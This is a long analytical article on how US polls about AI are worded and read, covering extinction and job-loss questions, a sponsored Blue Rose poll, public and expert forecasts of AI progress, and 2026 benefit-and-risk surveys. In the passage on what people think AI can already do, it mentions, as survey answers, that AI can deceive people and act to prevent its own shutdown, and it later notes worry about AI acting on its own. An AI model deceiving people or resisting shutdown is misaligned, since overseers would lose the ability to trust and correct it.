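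YouGov checked whether earlier questions had affected answers to its question about extinction. In its first April poll, 46% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but they had just read about the technology leaders' fears. In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question after the extinction questions, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say that AI couldn't possibly end humanity. The figure was again 46%. YouGov made several changes at once, so their effects might have cancelled out, but nothing suggests that the earlier questions had inflated the first result.

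An alien invasion, also on the list of causes, worried 25% of respondents, so part of the 46% for AI probably comes from people who express concern about whatever a survey names. YouGov also found that 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but only 43% were concerned about it ending at all, even though anyone with the first concern should also have the second. Mentioning a specific cause seems to make a danger easier to imagine.

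Blue Rose's polling has the same oddity in its questions about job loss. In March 2026, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose their job in the next year, and 56% were concerned that this would happen "because of artificial intelligence". Job losses caused by AI are only some of all job losses, so some of the concern about AI and jobs in polls like this comes from the mention of AI.

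Letting people answer in their own words avoids suggesting a reason for concern. When Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason, 9% mentioned job loss and 27% mentioned damage to human abilities and relationships. When Blue Rose asked directly about jobs, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer of them because of AI. Both findings can be true, since a person can have many concerns but only one main reason. A pollster who asks only about jobs won't learn what worries people most.

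### Does human-like language matter?

Critics of AI coverage often object to human-like language, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". If such language changed opinions, pollsters would have to keep it out of their survey introductions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans from Prolific between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Half of the texts used human-like language and half avoided it. For example, where one version described large models that "behave in ways" contrary to theory, the other used "exhibit patterns".

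Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they pooled the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of human-like language, and the other was inconclusive.

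Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and they lost confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected, but the result shows that the experiment could detect a change in opinion.

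If eight pages of human-like language have so little effect, one verb in a survey question is unlikely to have much. The experiment can't rule out small effects, or effects that build up over years of reading the news. Prolific's members also aren't typical of the public. Still, for a reader of polls, the facts and warnings in an introduction deserve more attention than its style.

### Sponsored questions

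Sponsors can use any of these choices to get a result they like. Langer Research, a polling firm, calls such results "manufactured data". A dispute over Blue Rose's 2026 slides shows how to judge such an accusation.

On 11 March 2026 Blue Rose asked 6,594 people from online panels which of two aims should be the government's more important priority as AI grows. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give tech companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% not sure. Trump voters also preferred it, by 50% to 24%.

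*Polling as Propaganda*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the whole exercise a "Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF is a think tank that has argued against precautionary rules for AI, and the article ends by promoting ITIF's own plan for workers who lose their jobs. ITIF has an interest in discrediting polls whose results favour restrictions on tech companies, but readers can check its criticisms against the slides.

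ITIF is largely right about the purpose of the research. Blue Rose's last slide before the contact details compares campaign videos by how much they increase support for Democrats, and reports that populist messages about AI work better than messages on other topics. The sample script beside it says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says there is no credible basis for that figure. Blue Rose has also produced slides for a campaign group, America Is All In, titled *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026).

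ITIF's criticism of the question itself is partly right. Forcing a choice is reasonable, since Pew recommends it over asking people whether they agree or disagree, but the two options have unequal downsides. Helping workers would lower tech companies' profits, which few respondents would feel, while helping companies would eliminate American jobs. A fairer question would give the first option a downside that ordinary people might notice, such as higher taxes or slower medical progress. The first option also combines new jobs, health care and limits on profits, so nobody can tell which of them people were choosing.

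Other parts of the charge are weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose primed people with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" and then treated their agreement as confirmation. But the question about a rigged economy also offered the opposite view, that things are mostly fair for everyone, and Blue Rose asked it in December 2025, three months before the question about workers and companies. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried the near-even split between optimists and pessimists, but it doesn't mention the other result on that slide, in which pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one.

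The 58% is therefore poor evidence of how many Americans would accept limits on tech profits. The same March survey provides better evidence that they want the government to do something. Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI. Only 15% chose the option that it shouldn't intervene, while 71% chose either new jobs or direct payments. Blue Rose also assumed in this question that AI would eliminate jobs, but it didn't make people choose between workers and companies.

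People who quote a poll result sometimes leave out the options that respondents chose between. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* reports that 58% of voters "agree" that helping displaced workers should be the government's "top priority". Blue Rose's respondents had picked this as the more important of two aims, rather than agreeing with a statement. A reader who doesn't know the other aim can't judge what the 58% means.

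### Surveys that brief people first

Some researchers give people information and arguments from both sides before asking their opinion. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. The questionnaire explained what AI programs do, gave examples such as ChatGPT, and described the programs' benefits and the concerns about them. It then presented a proposal to require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, hiring or medical coverage, to pass tests before general use.

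Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and judged how convincing each one was.

| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could harm millions, so government should act in advance | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can test its products faster than government can | 64% |
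| A fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands of people | 84% | Companies are already legally liable for harm | 62% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

Every argument convinced a majority, including those against the proposal. At least 43% of respondents must have found both arguments in the first row convincing. A campaigner on either side could quote one row as proof of public support, so the ratings mean little without the final verdict. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, with majorities of Republicans (84%), Democrats (81%) and independents (63%) in favour. Only 70% rated it above 5 on a scale where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least 9 points of the 79 came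 from people who found it just tolerable or worse.

An ordinary poll measures what people think now, given what they already know. If they have never heard of a proposal, they may make up an answer on the spot. In this survey, 31% of respondents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. A briefed survey estimates what the public would think if everyone heard the same facts and arguments. This helps a legislator who wants to know whether support would last after a debate. It is a worse guide than an ordinary poll to how people would vote tomorrow, because most voters won't have read the briefing.

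The estimate also depends on who writes the briefing. This one included a serious case against testing. The questionnaire credits the first opposing argument partly to a submission on ITIF's website, and 60% found that argument convincing. But the neutral description, which comes before the arguments, compares the proposal to the testing of new drugs, and this probably makes it sound more normal. Two of the arguments in favour describe real cases of people losing wages or medical treatment, while the arguments against are all general. The survey asked people's views on testing only after the briefing and had no comparison group that answered without it, so the results don't show how many people the briefing persuaded.

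### Checking a question

Most of these problems are visible to anyone who has the topline. These checks catch the common ones:

- Read the full question and every answer option, and note how many people chose the middle or weren't sure.
- Work out what people were judging: AI products, their own lives or society as a whole.
- If the question asks for agreement, turn the statement round and consider whether people might have agreed with that too.
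- If it offers a choice, compare the costs attached to each side.
- Look for two proposals in one question, since a single answer can't separate them.
- Read the introduction and the questions that came before.
- Find out who paid for the poll and whether they published all of it.
- Look for other polls that asked about the same thing in different words. A majority that survives several wordings is much safer to quote.

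## Asking how fast AI will advance, and how fast it should

Pollsters ask people what AI can do today, when it will gain some further ability, or whether it is moving faster than it should. A belief about today's AI is already right or wrong, and a forecast will be once its date arrives, but facts alone can't settle whether AI is moving too fast, because that depends partly on what people want. A person's answer to one of these questions is also a poor guide to their answers to the others. For example, someone can think chatbots are useless, expect little improvement by 2030, and still want companies to slow down because of data centres or scams.

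### What people think AI can already do

In autumn 2025 the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. The survey listed abilities and asked whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scores the answers out of 16. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. Many knew that AI can translate and recommend films, and that it can't feel emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

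The firm had to decide which answers were right. Whether AI can "deceive" depends on whether deceiving requires an intention, and the right answer about whether AI can run companies may soon change. Even so, the score measures something that people's own ratings of their knowledge don't. Of those with high scores, 86% thought somebody would eventually develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 71% of people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert.

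Some questions about today's AI have no agreed answer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which draws American adults from several opt-in panels. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 1,169 people whether any existing AI was sentient, defining sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. About 19% said yes, 42% said no and 39% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure would have raised the share answering yes to 31%.

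The name of the technology also affected these answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave "robots/AIs" an average of 67 for their ability to think analytically. A separate sample a few weeks later gave "large language models", the technology behind chatbots, a 58. The definition of robots and AIs included ones that "may exist now or in the future", so some people were probably rating machines that did not exist yet.

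### A forecast for 2028

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's survey, published in 2019, contains one of the earliest detailed forecasts by the American public. They asked 2,000 people how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined this as machines that outdo the median human at nearly every task that matters to today's economy, and told respondents to ignore jobs that law or culture reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. GovAI's chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports the respondents' answers.

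| Year | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% |

AI researchers had given much later dates in a 2016 survey. To compare the two groups, Zhang and Dafoe used the earlier survey's method, fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. The averaged curves put the chance at 50% by 2026 for the public and by 2061 for the researchers.

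Zhang and Dafoe's 54% is easy to confuse with a figure from the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, in which 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, so also by 2028. The poll's figure is a share of people, while Zhang and Dafoe's is the median probability respondents gave. If every American thought the chance was exactly 54%, the median probability would be 54%, but a poll asking whether the event was more likely than not should find 100% saying yes.

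The researchers in the 2016 survey had also answered a question about a more demanding milestone, machines that were better than all humans at all tasks. GovAI argues that this doesn't explain the gap between the public's forecasts and the researchers', and cites a pilot survey run on Mechanical Turk in July 2017. The median American in the pilot gave "human-level AI" a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, so the public again expected it much sooner than the experts did.

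GovAI says the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording it prints is different. The printed question is about computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is much easier to achieve than beating everyone at everything. So we can't tell from the pilot how the public would have answered the researchers' question. Pilot respondents gave probabilities 5 to 10 points lower than those in the main survey, even though matching an average person sounds easier than beating the median person at almost every task. This suggests that people paid limited attention to definitions. The difference between the samples could also explain it, since people with computing or engineering degrees gave somewhat lower probabilities in the main survey.

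### How much a median forecast can bear

Apart from the 54%, every figure in the table is 30, 50, 70, 88 or 97. This suggests that people chose from a few ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and that the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint. If so, nobody answered 54%, and the median fell on the border between the people at 50% and those at 70%. A slightly different sample could have moved it to either figure. For 2,000 people, the usual confidence interval for a median covers the answers from about the 48th percentile to the 52nd, which here would include both groups.

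Another difficulty is that "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea". GovAI lists all 2,000 respondents for each of the three dates, so everyone seems to have given a probability. When the same survey offered "I don't know" as an answer to whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity, 18% chose it. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 people have no view on the timing and answer 50%, while 480 answer less than 50% and 340 answer more. The median is then 50%, although most people with a view think the event is unlikely.

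The answers for later dates also raise doubts about how carefully people thought. A person who gives 54% by 2028 and 70% by 2038 must believe that, if the machines haven't arrived by 2028, the chance of their arriving in the following ten years is

$$\frac{70-54}{100-54} \approx 35\%$$

So another decade of work would be less likely to succeed than the first. That can be reasonable, because a failure by 2028 would show that the problem was harder than it looked. But people who had never heard of high-level machine intelligence could produce the same numbers by starting near the middle of the scale and going up a little for each later date. A pollster could check for this by asking a random half of the sample about 10, 20 and 50 years and the other half about 5, 10 and 20. If people have real forecasts, both halves should give about the same probability for 10 years.

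Other pollsters name an event and ask for the date. In the AIMS survey of 2023, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. This format has no natural place for people who think the event will never happen. If a share *q* of the sample gives a date and the rest say "never", the median for the whole sample is at this position among the people who gave dates:

$$\frac{0.5}{q}$$

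If 80% of respondents give a date and the rest say "never", the median for the whole sample is the 62.5th percentile of the dates given, instead of the 50th. Leaving out the people who say "never" therefore makes the median date too early.

The same arithmetic applies when a forecaster predicts when something will happen if it happens at all. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked AI experts for the probability that AGI would exist before 2100 and for the year it would arrive if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Together the two answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The experts' 75% point was 2065, again on the condition that AGI arrives, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around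 2057.

Even this group of specialists had trouble with terms. The article defines AGI as AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but a footnote describes it as beating the top human performance. The experts were also predicting opinions, because they were asked whether most of their fellow panellists would agree that AGI existed. If every member of a panel expects 30% of the others to call progress "rapid", that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report because of an error over this kind of question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

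### A Nobel-level discovery by 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions. It listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

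The public sample came from an opt-in panel run by the polling company Morning Consult. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full study, reports that the company drew a separate sample on each of eight days and collected 16,395 completed questionnaires. Removing repeat respondents left 10,980 people, whom the company weighted by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but not by AI use. If the panel overrepresents AI users, as opt-in panels usually do, and they expect faster progress than other people do, the true public figure is below 39%.

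The 39% also leaves out everyone who answered "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public did so, depending on the question, and the company's staff didn't have that option, though they could skip a question. If 21% were unsure about the Nobel question, the share of all adults who expected such a discovery by 2030 was only

$$0.39 \times (1-0.21) \approx 31\%$$

The share saying yes was 34%, with 12% unsure. Even if all the unsure people had leaned towards yes, the share would have been at most 52%, so leaving them out can't explain the gap between 34% and 91%.

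Anthropic's staff are a useful comparison because they work with the newest models every day, but they aren't a neutral panel of experts. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply for a job there, and employees have a financial interest in the company's success. The 1,334 who answered came from all departments, so many of them may not be researchers. Anthropic says their answers aren't company forecasts.

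The two groups may not have meant the same thing by "Nobel-level". Hardly any skilled professionals ever make a discovery worth a Nobel Prize, so "as well as a skilled professional" is a confusing standard for this task. Someone outside science might imagine a machine that chooses a problem and runs the experiments on its own. An Anthropic employee might count an AI system that finds the crucial idea while people do the laboratory work. Someone who knew that the 2024 chemistry prize went partly to researchers who built an AI program that predicts protein structures might set a lower standard still. People with different standards can all answer "not yet", so agreement about today's abilities doesn't show that the groups meant the same thing.

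Anthropic could check by asking some people in each group to describe a discovery that would count. Until then, questions without the word "Nobel" are better evidence of a real gap. On average, employed members of the public expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Only 5% of US workers, but more than half of the staff, expected it to be able to do at least 80%. These answers partly reflect different jobs, since a chatbot can do more of a programmer's work than a roofer's. The groups have also had different experiences with AI. Among people who already used it at work, 26% of the public and 59% of the staff said that a task took a quarter of the usual time or less.

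Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about how good AI will become, but much less about what effects that would have. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong.

Reports on the study may also quote economic growth rates for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Anthropic calculated these figures, which no respondent gave, by putting each person's answers into its own economic model and taking the median of the results. The public's figure uses only the 3,259 people who answered every question the model needed. Both rates depend on Anthropic's assumptions as well as on respondents' answers.

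Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, and the Nobel figure rose from 39% to 44%. The company had asked half of the August sample about 2027 instead of 2030. If it did the same in September and a fifth of people were unsure in each survey, the margin of error for the change would be about 2.3 points before adjusting for weighting. The rise is unlikely to be sampling error, though the kind of people who answered may have changed.

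### Public forecasts against expert ones

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups more regularly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also asks superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate, and a group from the general public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the public group as around 1,400 "especially engaged" people, so they may follow AI news more closely than most Americans do.

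Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, summarises 68 of these forecasts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the public's view matched the experts' only 9% of the time. When the two differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. Experts expected far higher scores on a difficult mathematics test by 2030 than the public did, and more taxi rides in driverless cars.

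The median expert forecast is that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's forecast of 10%. The Index's list of highlights misprints the expert figure as 80%. Later in the same chapter, the Index correctly gives 18% for 2030 but also prints 18% for 2027, which should be 8%. Murphy and colleagues give the 2030 median as 18%, and the forecasting page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, which quotes the panel's results, has 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The Index also puts the gap between experts and the public at 8.2 points and says that the top tenth of expert forecasts start at a little over 40%, neither of which is possible if the median is 80%.

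LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 included two questions about the length of software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. The evaluation group METR measures that length in the hours a human expert would need. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year when AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
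| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agree about the end of 2026 and are far apart on the eight-hour mark. To get from 1.5 hours to 3, the length has to double once, and the median member of the public expected that within about eight months. To get from 3 hours to 8, it has to double about 1.4 more times, and the public's forecasts allow about ten years for that. Taken together, the two medians imply that progress will slow to about a tenth of its speed. The experts' answers imply a slowdown too, but to roughly a fifth or a quarter. (The medians could come from different people, so this isn't necessarily any one person's view.)

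The short-term forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public may have meant 2037 more as a way of saying "quite a long time" than as a forecast.

On one question, the public gave AI a higher probability than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a list of famous and very difficult problems in mathematics.

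Oddly, the public expected AI much sooner than researchers in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, but expects it later than experts in LEAP. Experts' views and the technology have changed since the earlier survey, but so have the questions, which could make the same uncertain person seem optimistic in one survey and sceptical in the other. Zhang and Dafoe asked for the probability of something vague, and a person who answers "about fifty-fifty" will seem to expect it very soon. LEAP often asks for a quantity, such as a share of work hours, and a person with no firm view may give an answer close to today's low level.

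The groups also differ in how fast they change their minds. LEAP twice asked people how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

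Most Americans expect very capable AI to come eventually. Bryson Gillette described "expert-level" AI as able to pursue complex goals on its own and do as well as skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI as far better than the best humans at almost all mental work. Three quarters of adults thought that somebody would develop expert-level AI, and 15% thought that something would prevent it. For superhuman AI the figures were 67% and 23%, and people expected it to take much longer.

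These questions followed a briefing on which companies were trying to build each kind of AI, and that probably made both kinds seem more likely. But few respondents expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, although they had also been told that many researchers think it could.

### Whether the pace is right

On 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from NORC's random panel directly about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so "too quickly" is safely the median answer. Unlike many majorities in this field, this one doesn't depend on an opt-in panel or on how the pollster treats people in the middle.

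It is less clear what people mean when they say AI is developing "too fast". They are comparing the speed they perceive with the speed they want, so the share who give this answer can rise because AI seems to be accelerating or because people want it to develop more slowly than they did before. "Developing" might refer to the models' abilities, the number of products that use AI, or a nearby data centre. A majority for "too fast" therefore doesn't show that most people expect superhuman AI soon.

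Politics may also affect the answers. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too quickly", a gap of 22 points. In Pew's June survey, the parties were only 7 points apart on whether they were more concerned than excited. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S." a few weeks before the midterm elections. The same survey covered President Trump's handling of AI, which 31% approved of. Some Democrats may have been judging the government as much as the technology, though a majority of Republicans also answered "too quickly".

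People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News reported the same month that Americans preferred slowing AI's development to stopping it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Just Capital found 72% support for "pausing or slowing" development, but that answer combined two policies. Given the CBS result, some of the people who chose it would presumably have rejected a complete halt.

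When pollsters let people rate each policy separately, many support several at once. In Bryson Gillette's survey, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of adults must have supported both. Neither figure shows which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

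Bryson Gillette also asked how superhuman AI should be developed. About 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and roughly 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content with normal business practice or the fastest possible development. For expert-level AI, the report gives two different figures for this last group, "just under 1-in-10" in the opening summary and 17% on a later slide.

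In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Only about half that share told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever build superhuman AI, but 64% would either forbid it or insist on safety first. The similarity between 63% and 64% could be a coincidence, since the surveys were two years apart and used different samples and definitions. It could also be that about half of the people who support a "ban" mean "not until it's safe".

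Safety also drew the most agreement in AP-NORC's polling. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. But hardly anyone would call human control unimportant, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to support it, so the figure is a poor measure of how much delay people would accept. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask about a specific sacrifice, such as waiting five more years for a medicine that AI might help to discover.

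## What surveys of 2026 find on benefits and risks

In 2026, five pollsters using random samples asked Americans for their overall view of AI. The share with a positive view was 9% in two surveys and 42% in another. The average of the five is 22%, but adding a sixth poll that offered no middle answer would probably raise it, even if nobody had changed their mind. In November 2026, Roser, who writes for Our World in Data, compared the five surveys without averaging them. He looked at which side was ahead in each and considered the size of the lead separately.

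### Five surveys side by side

The surveys come from Pew Research Center, Gallup (2026) with Bentley University, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). Roser chose them because all five pollsters drew probability samples, weighted the results to match the adult population and published their full question wording. A rule like this works best if the writer adopts it before seeing any results, because there are enough polls on AI to support almost any conclusion.

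| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% | – | 55% |
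| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Will AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years be positive or negative? | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | – | 57% |

Negative answers were ahead in every survey. The smallest lead was 15 points, in the Ipsos survey. A lead has a wider margin of error than a single share, because a person who switches sides changes both shares at once:

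$$\text{margin of a lead} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. Ipsos gives a margin of 2 points for a single share, which implies an effective sample of about 2,400. The 15-point lead therefore has a margin of about 4 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to have reversed it. The other four leads also far exceed their margins. Quinnipiac's, for example, is 21 points with a margin of about 6. All five results could still be too negative if people who ignore pollsters' invitations like AI much better than those who answer.

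Roser concludes that wording matters but that surveys consistently find more Americans negative than positive about AI. Negative answers had a majority in three of the surveys, but not in Gallup's or Annenberg's, where the median respondent chose the middle answer.

Offering a middle answer also changes the ratio of negative to positive answers. Annenberg asked about the United States and Ipsos about society, which are similar subjects. The positive share was 24 points higher and the negative share 18 points higher in the survey without a middle answer. If opinion was the same in both surveys, people who would have chosen "equal" or "not sure" leaned slightly towards AI when they had to pick a side. Roser notes that negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey. In Ipsos's survey, the ratio is less than three to two. Both ratios are correct, but readers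 need to know the question to interpret them.

Most of the differences between surveys disappear when their questions match. In February and March 2026, three pollsters asked whether AI's effects would be positive, negative or equally both. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports Pew's version. Roser's rule would exclude YouGov's poll (2026) because it used an opt-in panel.

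| Survey | Subject | Positive | Equal | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | The US, next 10 years | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Society | 16% | 27% | 47% |

The positive shares are within a point of one another, although the questions used different time horizons and one sample was opt-in. YouGov's negative share is a few points higher than the others, a small difference compared with the 33-point gap between the highest and lowest positive shares in Roser's comparison.

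### Polls that Roser left out

Several other polls had similar results. According to The Washington Times (2026), 34% of the 1,000 registered voters in an NBC News poll in February and March thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and 57% thought the opposite. In the same poll, 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% had a negative one. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 54% of registered voters had an unfavourable view. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a 2025 University of Chicago poll in which about two in five Americans expected AI to hurt society more than help it.

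Three polls don't fit this pattern and need separate explanations. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. They split almost evenly, with 41% answering "good" and 40% "bad". The wording is a likely cause, because it directs people to a tool that many of them find useful. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, while about half didn't use chatbots.

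The second exception is more instructive. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, surveyed 2,519 adults from a commercial online panel in October 2025. About 45% agreed that using AI "in science and technology" would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Some people agree with anything, but because the researchers included both statements, a reader can cancel out that habit. Disagreeing with "worse" counts as a positive answer and disagreeing with "better" as a negative one:

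$$\text{positive} = \frac{45.4+34.6}{2} = 40\%, \qquad \text{negative} = \frac{34.9+25.9}{2} \approx 30\%$$

The positive lead is real and has little to do with the sample. When Eom and colleagues asked the same people about society, 49% chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risks and about 26% did so for its benefits. The difference probably comes from the words "science and technology". Wording can therefore reverse the result if it changes what people are judging. Roser's conclusion still holds for AI as a whole and its effects on society, which most of his five questions were about.

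The last exception, a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, is the hardest to explain. It found that 56% had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). NBC and Fox also asked voters whether their view was favourable or unfavourable, so neither the population nor the basic question explains why favourable views led by 20 points in this poll.

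Too many AI users in the sample wouldn't explain the HarrisX result either. Among Annenberg's respondents who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one, so even a sample made up entirely of such people would have been evenly split. If everyone in the middle had been made to choose a side, and had split in the proportions estimated above, these heavy users would have been positive by about 6 points. Earlier questions may also have influenced the result. HarrisX found that 72% agreed AI could save people time on repetitive tasks, and voters who had just considered that statement might have been more favorable to AI in the next question. Only the full questionnaire could settle this. Without it, the poll is better reported as an unexplained exception than averaged into the rest.

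### Medicine is the main hope

Annenberg asked what impact AI would have in 13 areas over the next ten years. It asked about seven of the areas in February and March and the other six in June and July.

| Area | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% |
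| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% |
| The environment | 15% | 48% |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% |
| Accuracy of online news | 12% | 51% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful, at 57% each. Even people who hadn't used AI in the past month were more positive than negative, by 31% to 27%. The result for China is harder to interpret because a "positive impact on competition" could mean an American advantage or less rivalry, and 30% weren't sure.

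People are less hopeful about AI in medical treatment than in medical discovery. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43% thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, and 45% thought it would do more harm than good. Quinnipiac also asked what people would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proved more accurate than a human. The tool alone was chosen by 3%, a human alone by 14%, and both by 81%.

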